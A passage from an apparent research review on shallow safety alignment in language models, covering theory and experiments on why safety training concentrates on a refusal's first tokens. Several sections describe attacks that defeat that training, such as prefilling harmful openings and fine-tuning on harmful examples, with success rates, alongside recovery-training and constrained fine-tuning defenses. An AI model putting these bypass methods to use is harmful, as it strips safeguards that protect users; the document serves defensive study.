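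The size of the push therefore depends on more than harm information. Young shows that, after any given prefix, the squared length of the covariance is at most the variance of $h_t$ times the average squared length of the token gradient. At the logits, these two factors are 0.09 and 0.5 for the reasoning step, and 0.16 and 0.32 for the answer. The answer has more effect on harm, but the model is less uncertain about which answer to write, so the answer's token gradients are smaller on average.

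### The harm horizon

Young defines the harm horizon as the smallest $k$ for which the first $k$ tokens determine the harm score. Harm information is zero at every later position, so the expected gradient there is also zero. In the first example, the horizon is the opening token.

In the reasoning example, the horizon is the answer, and the reasoning step comes before it. The theorem thus doesn't favor early tokens. Tokens after the decision get no push, and tokens before it get one only if they influence it. In a mathematics problem where only the final number counts, a line of working that makes the right number more likely gets a push, which is one way that feedback on an answer can also change the reasoning. To derive shallow safety alignment from the theorem, Young must also assume that the first few tokens usually settle whether a response is harmful.

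The opening of a real refusal rarely makes the score completely certain. Suppose that 1% of the responses that open with "I" slip into compliance a hundred tokens later, all at the same position. The horizon is then at least a hundred tokens in, because the score is still uncertain until that point. But the logit entry for the slip, averaged over all responses, is only 0.005, compared with 0.25 for the opening. In practice, the expected gradient is likely to shrink along a refusal without reaching zero at any sharp boundary.

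The KL penalty determines how far these pushes move the model. In the first example, the best trade-off multiplies the odds of "Sure" by $e^{-\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1$, the probability of "Sure" falls from 0.50 to 0.27, the KL divergence at the opening is 0.11, and the second token keeps its old probabilities. More generally, Young derives an upper limit for small $\lambda$, where the KL divergence at position $t$ is at most a constant times $\lambda^2 I_t$. Positions with little harm information therefore stay near the reference model, but positions with a lot of it don't necessarily move far.

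Young concludes that shallow alignment is the optimal result of the standard objective, so more data or better optimisation would not fix it. Young proposes adding a penalty when the model fails to return to a refusal at later positions.

### From expected gradients to actual updates

The zero in Young's theorem is an average over all the responses the model could write. Real training uses a limited sample, and most reinforcement learning methods for language models give every token in a response the same signal, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes.

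In the first example, a response's push on a logit is its harm minus the average of 0.5, multiplied by the gradient of the written token's log-probability with respect to that logit. At the opening, the push on the logit of "Sure" is 0.25 for every response, whether it complies or refuses. At the irrelevant second token, the push on either option's logit is +0.25 or −0.25, equally often. A single response therefore pushes the irrelevant token as hard as the deciding one, but in a random direction. Averaged over 16 responses, the push on the irrelevant token is typically about 0.06 in size, a quarter of the push on the opening.

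If 1,000 irrelevant tokens in a long response each get an independent push of this size on separate logits, their combined gradient is about eight times as long as the gradient of the opening. Most of the gradient in that one batch then comes from tokens whose expected gradient is zero. Most of this noise cancels over many updates, but what remains can still make a model's wording drift, especially in RLVR without a KL penalty.

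Young says the analysis covers DPO, but the theorem assumes that the model being trained wrote the responses. If that model wrote both responses in every DPO pair, the same argument works for the first update when the chance that a labeler prefers a response replaces its harm score. The argument fails when people or other models wrote the responses, because the pushes towards their style then add up even where no labeler cares about it.

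In a real model all positions share the same parameters, but the derivation in Young's main text also treats the parameters at each position as separate. Suppose that raising one parameter by 1 raises the logit of "I" at the opening by 1 and the logit of "let", late in a refusal, by 0.5. If training raises this parameter by 1 to change the opening, the probability of "I" rises from 0.50 to 0.73 and that of "let" from 0.50 to 0.62. The KL divergence at the late position is then 0.03, even though the expected harm gradient there is zero.

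An appendix to Young's paper addresses this by distinguishing functional change, which affects harm, from incidental change, which shared parameters carry to positions where it has no effect on harm. A researcher could test this distinction by restoring the reference model's probabilities at all positions beyond the harm horizon and letting the trained model write the rest. If the change at those positions is incidental, the responses should be no more harmful than before. If they become more harmful, training had taught the model something useful there.

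Some change does occur at late positions. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, measured a KL divergence of about 0.5 there in one Llama model, compared with 1.8 at early positions. The tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. This fits the idea of incidental change, but safety training need not be the cause, because an assistant's training also covers style and helpfulness.

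Young also treats harm as fixed and known. In practice a reward model estimates it, and errors in the estimate can make training push at positions that have no effect on real harm. The reward model's scores may also depend on qualities other than harm. If a refusal that suggests a locksmith scores higher, the opening no longer determines the score, and training also pushes on the tokens that introduce the suggestion. The theorem still holds for such a reward, but the horizon moves towards the end of the response. The horizon also differs from prompt to prompt, and Young offers no way to combine results across prompts into one measure of depth.

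Young's main text reports no experiments. It relies on earlier measurements showing that the KL divergence is largest at the start of a response. Those measurements fit the theory, but they don't include harm information, so they don't test the theory's central claim that the change at each position follows the harm information there.

### When the model already predicts the refusal

Lyu and colleagues start from the base model's ability to continue text. Once a response begins "I cannot fulfill your request", even a model without safety training can write the rest of the refusal. It can also finish a harmful answer that has already begun. They call this tendency autoregressive consistency.

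Their formal assumption is strong. For any small number $\epsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model gives every next token in the training response a probability above $1 - \epsilon$. The assumption covers both the refusals and the harmful responses in the data.

From this they derive a limit on late gradients. When one token has nearly all the probability, small changes to the logits hardly move the probabilities. If $A$ is the matrix of derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the logits, the sum of its squared entries satisfies

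$$\|A\|_F^2 \;\le\; 1 - \sum_v \pi(v)^2 \;<\; 2\epsilon$$

If $C$ is a limit on how strongly the logits respond to the model's parameters, the gradient of a late token's log-probability satisfies

$$\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\| \;<\; \frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}, \qquad t > t_c$$

The limit applies to DPO and to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses, in this case refusals. Both methods add up the gradients from each token, so late tokens that the model predicts well contribute little to training.

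With $\epsilon = 0.01$, Lyu and colleagues' limit is about $0.14\,C$ per token. The softmax formula gives a tighter limit, because a token's logit gradient has length at most $\sqrt{2}\,(1-\pi)$, the expression Yang and colleagues used for their upper bound. At a probability of 0.99 this is 0.014, so late gradients can be ten times smaller than Lyu and colleagues' limit.

The argument is much weaker at the probabilities that Lyu and colleagues measured. They took 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful response, and recorded the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each next token. The average rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. They point out that this is high for ordinary language, where many wordings are possible, and say it supports a "soft empirical analogue" of their assumption.

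But with $\epsilon = 0.5$, the limit on the parameter gradient is $2C$, which is looser than the $\sqrt{2}\,C$ limit that always holds because a logit gradient can't be longer than $\sqrt{2}$. The ℓ1 norm from the softmax formula, $2(1-\pi)$, is linear in the probability, so late tokens with an average probability of 0.5 have an average norm of 1. An early token's norm can be at most 2, or twice the average for late tokens at the start of training. In a refusal with five early tokens and 95 late ones, the early norms add up to at most 10 and the late ones to about 95.

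A weaker version of the explanation could still be right for another reason, which Lyu and colleagues don't prove. Averaged over many examples in the same context, the SFT push on a token's logit is the token's frequency in the data minus its probability under the model. If half of the refusals in the data use "let" and half use "get", and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the individual pushes are large but cancel. At the opening they don't cancel, because nearly every refusal begins with one of a few phrases and the base model often begins differently. On this reading, the average push is small wherever the base model's probabilities match the wording of refusals, even if the model isn't certain of any particular word.

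Lyu and colleagues extend their result from one update to many. After each step, $\epsilon$ grows by an amount that depends on the step's size, so late tokens stay predictable if the parameters move only a short distance in total. If $\epsilon$ starts at 0.01 and may grow by 0.1, the total movement, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network, must stay below 0.23. If $\epsilon$ starts at 0.5, the limit is 0.07. The theorem also assumes that training succeeds at the early positions, so it doesn't show that such a small movement is enough to teach a model to refuse.

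This condition may hold less well under DPO than under SFT, because DPO pushes harder on a rejected token as the token becomes less probable. The late tokens of a harmful response may start out predictable and become less so because of training.

### Telling the explanations apart

The two explanations correspond to the two factors in Young's limit on the covariance. The covariance can be small because the choice of token has little effect on harm (Young's explanation) or because the token gradients are small (Lyu and colleagues' explanation).

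The factors are not independent. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* that the information the next token carries about the outcome cannot exceed the entropy at that position, a measure of the model's uncertainty about what to write. A token therefore carries little information about harm where the model is almost certain what to write. High entropy doesn't guarantee much information about harm, since the model may be undecided between "let" and "get" when the choice doesn't affect harm. Entropy also affects how hard training pushes on a token. *GMTS* (2026) found that the length of a token's log-probability gradient rises roughly in proportion to entropy.

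The explanations differ in the following cases. The RLHF column gives the ℓ1 norm of the expected harm gradient at the logits, where the expectation is over responses that reach the position. The SFT column gives the norm for one training example. In each case, a single alternative token has the remaining probability.

| Token in the training refusal | Probability before training | Does the choice affect harm? | RLHF | SFT |
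|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I", when the alternative is "Sure" | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 | 1 |
| "I", in a model that nearly always complies | 0.001 | Yes | 0.002 | 2 |
| "let", when the alternative is "get" | 0.5 | No | 0 | 1 |
| The second half of "locksmith" | 0.99 | No | 0 | 0.02 |

For the second half of "locksmith", both explanations predict almost no change, so measurements on such tokens can't distinguish between them. Many late tokens in a standard refusal are like this.

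The model that nearly always complies is more informative. Its opening word determines whether the response is harmful, but it so rarely begins a refusal with "I" that RLHF has almost no variation in harm to learn from. SFT on a refusal gives that same word nearly the largest possible push. If SFT alone produced a model that had changed only at the opening, Young's theorem could not explain the change, because SFT uses no harm score.

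Words like "let" and "get" could be used for a test within RLHF. A researcher could sample continuations to find late positions where the choice of word doesn't affect harm, then compare positions where the base model was uncertain with those where it was nearly sure. Young's theorem predicts only incidental change at both, with no systematic change. If the uncertain positions change more, the cause could also be sampling noise, which is larger where token gradients are larger. Repeating the training with different random samples would help identify noise, which should shift the words' probabilities in different directions each time.

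A more direct experiment would change which part of a response determines its score. For example, the score could depend only on whether the last sentence contains a warning. If Young's argument is right, the changes from training should then move to the last sentence and to anything earlier that makes a warning more likely. If predictability explains where the changes occur, they should have no reason to move, unless the base model was also unsure how to write the last sentence.

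The same experiment would test a third explanation. Bach and colleagues argue that early tokens get stronger gradients because they depend on less preceding text and influence every later prediction. Gradients from later terms of the loss do flow back through the computation at earlier positions, but they improve the prediction of later tokens and don't directly change the probabilities of the early ones. If position were nevertheless the main cause, the change should stay near the beginning of the response even when the last sentence decides the score.

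For SFT and DPO, the corresponding experiment would keep the decision in the opening and change the wording that follows. One model would train on standard refusals, and another on refusals with the same openings followed by unusual but consistent phrasing. If Lyu and colleagues' explanation is right, the second model should change much more on later tokens, even though the openings settle the question of harm equally early in both.

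## How far into a refusal does safety training reach?

Qi, Panda and colleagues introduced the idea of shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, based on experiments with the open model families Llama 2 (2023) and Gemma (2024). Later work found the same weakness in newer models, and found training methods that affect tokens later in the response.

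The depth of safety training can mean how many words of a refusal it made more probable, or how far into a harmful answer the model can still switch to refusing. Most measurements concern harmful answers.

### Starting a base model with a refusal

Qi and colleagues gave the aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, and it began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then supplied openings like these to base models, which had no safety training, and let them write the rest. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The table gives the share rated 5.

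| Supplied opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The aligned models scored 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma) with no supplied opening. Most of the difference between a base model and an aligned one therefore disappears once the base model has begun to refuse, because it learned in pretraining how refusals continue.

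These percentages are also rough estimates of expected harm after a given prefix, the quantity in Young's theory. For the Llama base model, expected harm falls from 0.69 to 0.16 after "I cannot" and to 0.05 after "I cannot fulfill". Because the third word still lowers expected harm, the harm horizon is beyond the first two words even in a stock refusal.

The experiment shows that changing the opening of a response would be enough to make a model look safe. To find out whether real safety training changes only the opening, Qi and colleagues compared aligned and base models token by token.

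### Where aligned and base models differ

For each of the 330 instructions, they obtained a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had lost its safety training. They ran the aligned and base models on these answers and computed the KL divergence between the two models at each position. In both families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

At the first position, the context contains only the request, so the KL divergence reflects the aligned model's tendency to refuse. From the second position on, the context also contains the beginning of a harmful answer. A low KL divergence there means that the aligned model continues the answer much as the base model would. It doesn't measure how much training changed the later wording of refusals, because the text contains no refusals.

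Suppose the base model begins a harmful answer half the time and finishes 90% of the ones it begins, for an overall rate of 45%. If training lowers the chance of beginning to 0.1% and changes nothing else, the overall rate falls to 0.09%. But if someone else supplies the beginning, the model still finishes the answer 90% of the time.

Qi and colleagues tested how far safety training reaches by supplying Llama-2-7B-Chat with the first tokens of harmful answers. The model's responses were harmful 42.1% of the time after 5 tokens, 57.0% after 40, and 47.9% after 160. About half of the responses avoided the highest harm rating, which could be due to safety training or to the base model's own tendencies. Measuring the base model's rate from the same openings would help separate these explanations.

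They attribute the pattern to the text the model is trained on. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the example responses, and nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer and then refuses. In RLHF, the model learns from its own responses. If only one in a thousand begins harmfully, the model has very few chances to learn to stop and refuse.

This explanation differs from both theories in the previous section. Young's harm horizon concerns positions where the outcome is already settled, and Lyu and colleagues' autoregressive consistency concerns tokens that the model already predicts. Here, switching to a refusal might greatly reduce the harm, and the model might be unsure what to write, but the position rarely comes up in training, so the average over prefixes in Young's gradient formula would give it little weight.

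### What later fine-tuning changes first

Fine-tuning an aligned model can undo its safety training, and this also happens mainly at the start of the response. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a small set of harmful examples, the loss and gradient were much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones, and the model's probabilities changed most there. Its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates and to 87.9% after six.

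Under the softmax formula, gradients should be large at the early tokens, because the aligned model puts nearly all its probability on opening with a refusal and very little on any other opening. Later tokens of a harmful answer are more probable because the answer is already under way. Most examples also push the opening in the same direction, away from the refusal.

When the data was harmless, the gradient was also largest at the start of the response. Llama-2-7B-Chat had learned to begin ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the new examples went straight to a database query or a summary. After ten updates on the database task, 13.6% of the model's responses to harmful requests were harmful, compared with 14.9% after more than 600 updates. For the summarisation task, the figures were 22.1% and 25.5%.

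No one scored these examples for harm, so harm information can't explain why their gradients were largest at the start. Qi and colleagues suggest that the large updates to one kind of opening also disrupted the other. But this effect isn't universal, since fine-tuning Gemma-1.1-7B-IT on the same two tasks raised its rate from 1.8% to only 2.8% on one and 2.0% on the other.

### Measurements on newer models

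Bach and colleagues measured the fall in KL divergence from 1.8 to 0.5 in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. They covered only about the first 20 tokens of a response, roughly a sentence, and the divergence could be lower still after that.

Bach and colleagues also looked at which tokens account for the difference. They call a token base-favoured at a given position if

$$\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) > \pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

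In harmful contexts, the paper reports about 45 such tokens at each of the first three positions and about 35 from position 15 on. In harmless contexts, the counts were about 30 and 25. They depend on a cut-off, since a vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens. An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), justifies a limit of 100 tokens on the grounds that these capture most of the distribution.

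The most frequent base-favoured tokens were mostly formatting, such as the end-of-text token and line breaks, rather than harmful words. Bach and colleagues infer that safety training changes the model's style as well as its willingness to help, and that base-favoured tokens appear where this change is incomplete.

The definition doesn't support that second inference. Probabilities sum to one, so whenever training raises one token's probability, it must lower another's, and the lowered token becomes base-favoured. If training had changed nothing at a position, there would be no base-favoured tokens there. So if training had changed the opening most, we would expect the higher count found there. In the 2025 version, Bach and colleagues report that these tokens became more frequent after a method designed to complete the safety training, which also fits this reading. The counts also come from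 comparing the Llama 3.1 base model with the aligned version of Llama 3, an earlier release, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with safety training.

In a second experiment, Bach and colleagues lowered the logits of tokens the base model favoured while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, in proportion to the gap between the two models. This exaggerated the changes training had already made. The rate of harmful responses after a supplied four-token opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Any refusal had to begin at the fifth token or later, so training must have moved some probability towards refusing at those positions, although not enough to show in normal use.

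That is some evidence against the idea that late changes are incidental, unless the first four tokens had not yet determined whether the response would be harmful. The intervention was also drastic, with a KL divergence of 6 to 10 from the base model. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, but most of those benchmarks are multiple choice and reveal little about the model's prose.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, measured refusals much further into harmful answers. They tested models including Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and looked for refusal phrases in the 50 tokens after a supplied opening. Refusal rates were close to 100% with no opening and below 10% after a few dozen harmful tokens. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly, but was below 25% after 100 tokens. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers may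 have trained newer ones differently.

The models could still recognise harm partway through an answer. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even 500 tokens in. In open models, a simple classifier could identify harmful text from the model's internal state at this marker with over 99.5% accuracy. Safety training seems to have tied refusing to the start of a turn, so a model partway through an answer rarely refuses, even though it has the information it needs to do so.

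### Do shorter dependency chains explain the pattern?

Bach and colleagues' explanation from position rests on what they call shorter dependency chains: the gradients of later tokens supposedly weaken as they pass through a longer context. They define the quantity that would test this claim,

$$\left\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right\|$$

but they don't report measuring it at different positions.

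The architecture gives little reason to expect such weakening. All these models are transformers, in which every prediction passes through the same number of layers and attention connects each position directly to the ones before it. The hundredth token has more context than the first, but its gradient doesn't have to travel back through 99 successive steps.

Qi and colleagues measured gradients by position and found the largest at the opening of the response. The loss was also largest there, so position and the tokens' low probability under the model explain the result equally well. Distinguishing the two requires a model that makes its decision later in the response.

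*ShallowDefend* (2026) studies models that first write an assessment of the request and then a token that records their decision. The KL divergence between an aligned and an unaligned version was spread over the assessment rather than concentrated at the first few tokens, peaked near the decision token and then faded. If chain length were the main cause, the peak should have stayed at the beginning.

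This fits Young's theory, in which training acts on the decision and whatever leads up to it. It could also fit an explanation based on surprise, if the decision was the least predictable part of the training examples. Both versions differed sharply from the base model at the first token, because they began with an assessment while the base model started answering. Where the change appears therefore depends on the comparison model, since comparing with the base model picks up the new format as well as the safety training.

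Late tokens could still be somewhat harder to train because of their position, but different training data can produce large changes well past the opening of a response, even with the same architecture.

### Training a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues' main method for deepening alignment uses what they call safety recovery examples. Each one consists of a harmful request, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer and then a refusal. The loss is

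$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

where $h_{\le k}$ is the harmful beginning and $r$ is the refusal. The model learns to produce the refusal but doesn't learn to produce the harmful beginning, which serves only as context. In half of the cases $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 requests of this kind. They mixed in harmless requests with the model's own earlier answers, to keep it from changing its ordinary behaviour. The KL divergence from the base model rose at later positions in harmful answers. As Qi and colleagues point out, this alone doesn't show that the model became safer, because KL divergence has no direction. The evidence for that comes from the rate of harmful responses after supplied openings. They also varied the largest value of $k$ in training:

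| Longest harmful beginning in training | After 5 tokens | After 20 | After 40 | After 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery examples | 42.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 50 tokens | 1.5% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 14.8% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

Training a model on harmful beginnings of up to 5 tokens did little to teach it to return to refusing after 40 tokens. Training on beginnings of up to 25 tokens cut the harmful rate after 160 tokens by more than half. Some of the protection therefore extended beyond the trained depth, though it weakened there.

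Zhang and colleagues found a similar decline in a recovery-trained version of Gemma 2. After 500 harmful tokens, it refused 47% to 61% of requests across four sets, compared with at most 1.3% for the original model. Training it for 50 updates on ordinary instructions then cut its refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%.

Ordinary performance fell only slightly in Qi and colleagues' tests. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its scores in mathematics and programming hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues report that recovery training made Llama 2 refuse more harmless requests, but their results show no such increase for Gemma 2. The original Gemma 2 refused 14.0% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the recovery-trained version refused 12.8%.

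*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a staged method that changes the order of training, and measures how far training lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe response. Between positions 20 and 100, the average drop was 3.3 with the baseline method and 9.0 with the staged one. In natural logarithms, a drop of 3.3 makes a token 27 times less probable. The baseline therefore changed late tokens considerably too, so "shallow" is a matter of degree and may depend on the measure. These drops also don't show whether the probability moved to a refusal, a different harmful wording or nonsense.

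### Young's recovery penalty

Young's proposed penalty for failing to turn back uses a set of recovery tokens, such as "I" and "Sorry", that could begin a refusal. After each harmful prefix, the penalty is proportional to the probability that the next token is not one of them. Let $p_0$ be the base model's probability of a recovery token and $p^*$ the probability that best balances the penalty against the KL divergence. Beyond the harm horizon, Young proves that

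$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \mu\gamma^{t-1}$$

where $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty and $\gamma$, which is at most 1, can make it weaker at later positions. The penalty simply adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of recovery.

Suppose the base model would recover 1% of the time, a log-odds of −4.6. With $\mu = 5$ and $\gamma = 1$, the log-odds rise to 0.4 and the probability to 60%. The KL divergence at that position is then 2.1, about four times what Bach and colleagues measured at later positions in Llama 3.1. If $\gamma$ is 0.98, the shift at the hundredth token is only 0.68, and the probability of recovery there is about 2%.

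The effect of a given shift depends on how likely the base model is to recover. If that probability is one in a million, a shift of 5 in log-odds raises it only to about 0.015%, and reaching 50% takes a shift of 13.8. This could help explain why recovery gets harder as a harmful answer gets longer, provided that the base model also becomes less likely to refuse.

The formula assumes that a harmful prefix is as common in the model's own responses as in the set used for the penalty. The KL term in the objective averages over the model's own responses, so it gives little weight to these prefixes, which an aligned model rarely writes. If a prefix is 100 times as common in the penalty set as in the model's responses, the shift is 100 times as large as the formula gives. In principle, a model could learn to stop partway through a harmful answer with almost no change to its ordinary answers. But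 the model uses the same parameters at every position, so training it to say "Sorry" in the middle of a harmful answer may also make it break off harmless ones.

Young has not trained a model with this penalty. The penalty's definition of recovery is also crude, since a response can contain "I" and go on to comply. Young notes that stopping midway through an answer is sometimes worse than finishing it and adding context.

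### Bach and colleagues' completion loss

Bach and colleagues turned their intervention on base-favoured tokens into a training method. At each position in a harmful response, they select the 100 tokens whose logits in the base model most exceed those in the aligned model. Calling this set $M$, the completion loss is proportional to

$$\sum_{v \in M} z_v^2$$

where $z_v$ is the token's logit in the model being trained. They combine it with a loss that keeps the model close to a "teacher", whose logits are those of the aligned model plus 20% of its difference from the base model.

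The squared penalty pulls logits towards zero. With the other logits held fixed, this lowers a token's probability if its logit was positive and raises it if its logit was negative. The method is therefore a less precise penalty on base-favoured tokens than its description implies.

They compared it with recovery examples on Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Training | Harmful responses after a supplied opening |
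|---|---|
| Original model | 23.0% |
| With recovery examples | 0.8% |
| With the completion loss | 0.5% |

The test set had 384 requests, so 0.8% is three harmful responses and 0.5% is two. The experiment shows that both methods work well on this model but gives no reason to prefer one. The original model's rate of 23.0% is well below the 42% to 57% that Qi and colleagues found for the same model, but the two groups used different requests, openings and judges, so their rates are hard to compare.

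The completion loss left a higher rate of harmful responses on newer models. That rate fell from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama 3.1, from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen 2.5, and from 96.1% to 16.4% for Qwen 3. Bach and colleagues didn't report results for recovery examples on these models, so it isn't clear whether the newer models are harder to change or the method suits them less well.

These tests all begin with harmful text that someone else supplied. They are a good way to check whether a model can stop after such an opening, but they leave out responses that become harmful gradually and those that open with a refusal and then comply. A model could recover from an abrupt harmful opening, which resembles its recovery training, and still fail to stop one that develops slowly.

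### Keeping the refusal during later fine-tuning

If a few tokens carry most of a model's safety training, protecting them might be enough to preserve it. Qi and colleagues tested this with a fine-tuning loss that limits how far each token can move from the aligned model:

$$-\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

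This fine-tuning loss resembles the DPO loss, but it has a separate $\beta_t$ for each position and no rejected response. Its gradient is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient times a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable. $\beta_t$ is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token's log-probability has risen by 2, its weight is 0.04 at the third position and 0.90 at the tenth. Later tokens can therefore adapt to the new task while the opening stays almost fixed.

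After fine-tuning on harmful examples, 88.9% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses were harmful with the standard loss and 4.6% with the constrained loss. For Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, the figures were 81.6% and 1.9%. The constraint reduced performance more on some tasks than on others. On school mathematics, Llama 2's accuracy was 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it, while Gemma's accuracy did not fall.

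In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that the constraint worked less well on newer models. They fine-tuned four models on school mathematics with a tenth of the data replaced by harmful examples. They also tested their own method, which protects 50 "safety tokens" wherever they might occur in a response. The table gives the rate of harmful responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

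| Model | Before fine-tuning | Standard loss | Constraint on initial tokens | Constraint on safety tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.0% | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.0% | 77.0% | 34.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 86.0% | 42.5% | 14.5% |

The constraint on initial tokens did better on another set of requests, where it cut Qwen 2.5's rate from 71.3% to 10.9%. But it limited that model's mathematics accuracy to 56.0%, compared with 81.7% for the standard loss and 80.9% for Wang and colleagues' method.

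Wang and colleagues found the safety tokens by comparing the aligned and base versions of Qwen 2.5 on the aligned model's safe responses. This is one of the few measurements made on refusals. For each token in the vocabulary, they averaged the difference in probability over all positions. The top ten were "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Words like "or" and "provide" rarely begin a refusal, so training seems to have changed some of the later wording too. The average doesn't show where in the response those changes occurred, and it is biased towards common words.

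Adding 5 to the logits of these 50 tokens at every step while Qwen2.5-7B was writing cut harmful responses from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same to random tokens had almost no effect. Blocking the 50 tokens completely raised the rate only to 41.5%. The rate should have risen much more if safe behaviour depended on these particular words, so the model evidently has other ways to avoid a harmful answer. The drop to 0.5% is also less informative than it looks, because adding 5 to a logit multiplies a token's odds by about 150, and text full of "I" and "cannot" could count as harmless without being a sensible refusal.

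Most of the method's success comes from changing the reference predictions that the fine-tuned model is kept close to, rather than from the choice of tokens. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 on news classification with the same share of harmful data, keeping the whole vocabulary close to the aligned model gave a harmful rate of 73.0%. Restricting the constraint to the 50 tokens lowered this to 69.0%, giving more weight to the most important ones lowered it to 51.5%, and changing the reference predictions lowered it to 10.5%. In a harmful training example, the aligned reference model also reads the harmful answer so far, and its tendency to refuse fades with each token, so there may be few refusals for the constraint to preserve beyond the opening. Wang and colleagues therefore mixed in the predictions the reference model makes without the user's request, which harmful text distorts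 less.

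## Which tokens change in ordinary answers and in mathematical reasoning?

The first few words of a refusal usually determine whether the response is harmful. A recipe or a solution to a mathematics problem has no such opening, so the tokens that determine its quality could be anywhere. Researchers have compared a model's predictions before and after training at every position of a response. The predictions change little at most positions, but the exact share of these positions depends on the training method, the measure of change and the text.

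### Comparing two models on the same text

As in the studies of refusals, both models process the same finished text, and the researcher compares their predictions at each position. The measures include the log-ratio, the KL divergence and the base rank, which is the written token's rank by probability in the base model, with 1 for the most probable token.

Some studies use the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with their average $m$:

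$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{base}} \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\pi_{\mathrm{base}} + \pi_\theta)$$

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence between two models' token probabilities ranges from 0 to log 2, or 0.69, even when one model gives zero probability to a token that the other allows. If there are two possible tokens and training raises the probability of one from 0.50 to 0.90, the JS divergence is 0.10, a common threshold for a large change.

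These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose the base model gives "so" a probability of 0.52 and "but" 0.48, and training changes them to 0.47 and 0.53. The JS divergence is only 0.001, but a system that always picks the most probable token now writes "but", and everything after it may differ. If training instead raises "so" from 0.52 to 0.99, the JS divergence is 0.18, but the base rank of "so" is 1, as it would be if training had changed nothing.

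The divergence between two models also depends on which text they are compared on. Suppose a trained model starts a solution by checking small cases, while its base model goes straight to a formula. On the trained model's solution, the two differ at the opening, but the base model may predict the rest well once the first case is in its context. On the base model's solution, they may also differ later, wherever the trained model would have stopped to check. A response from a dataset may be one that neither model would have written. Low divergence on the trained model's text therefore means that the base model can predict each token from the ones before it, which is easier than producing the whole response itself.

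### Style words in early chat models

In an influential early comparison, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 1,000 instructions, always taking its most probable token, and then found each token's rank in the base model's predictions. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first (77.7% of positions), marginal if it ranked second or third (14.5%), and shifted if it ranked lower (7.8%). At these rates, a 200-token answer would contain about 45 tokens that were not the base model's top prediction, including about 16 outside its top three.

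The shifted tokens mostly concerned style and safety. They included "Thank", "Hello" and "glad", list openers such as "Here", and words that introduce a caution, such as "However", "sorry" and the first part of "Remember". Factual words mostly did not shift. In an answer about the Chihuahua, for example, the base model also ranked the breed's name first when given the chat model's preceding text.

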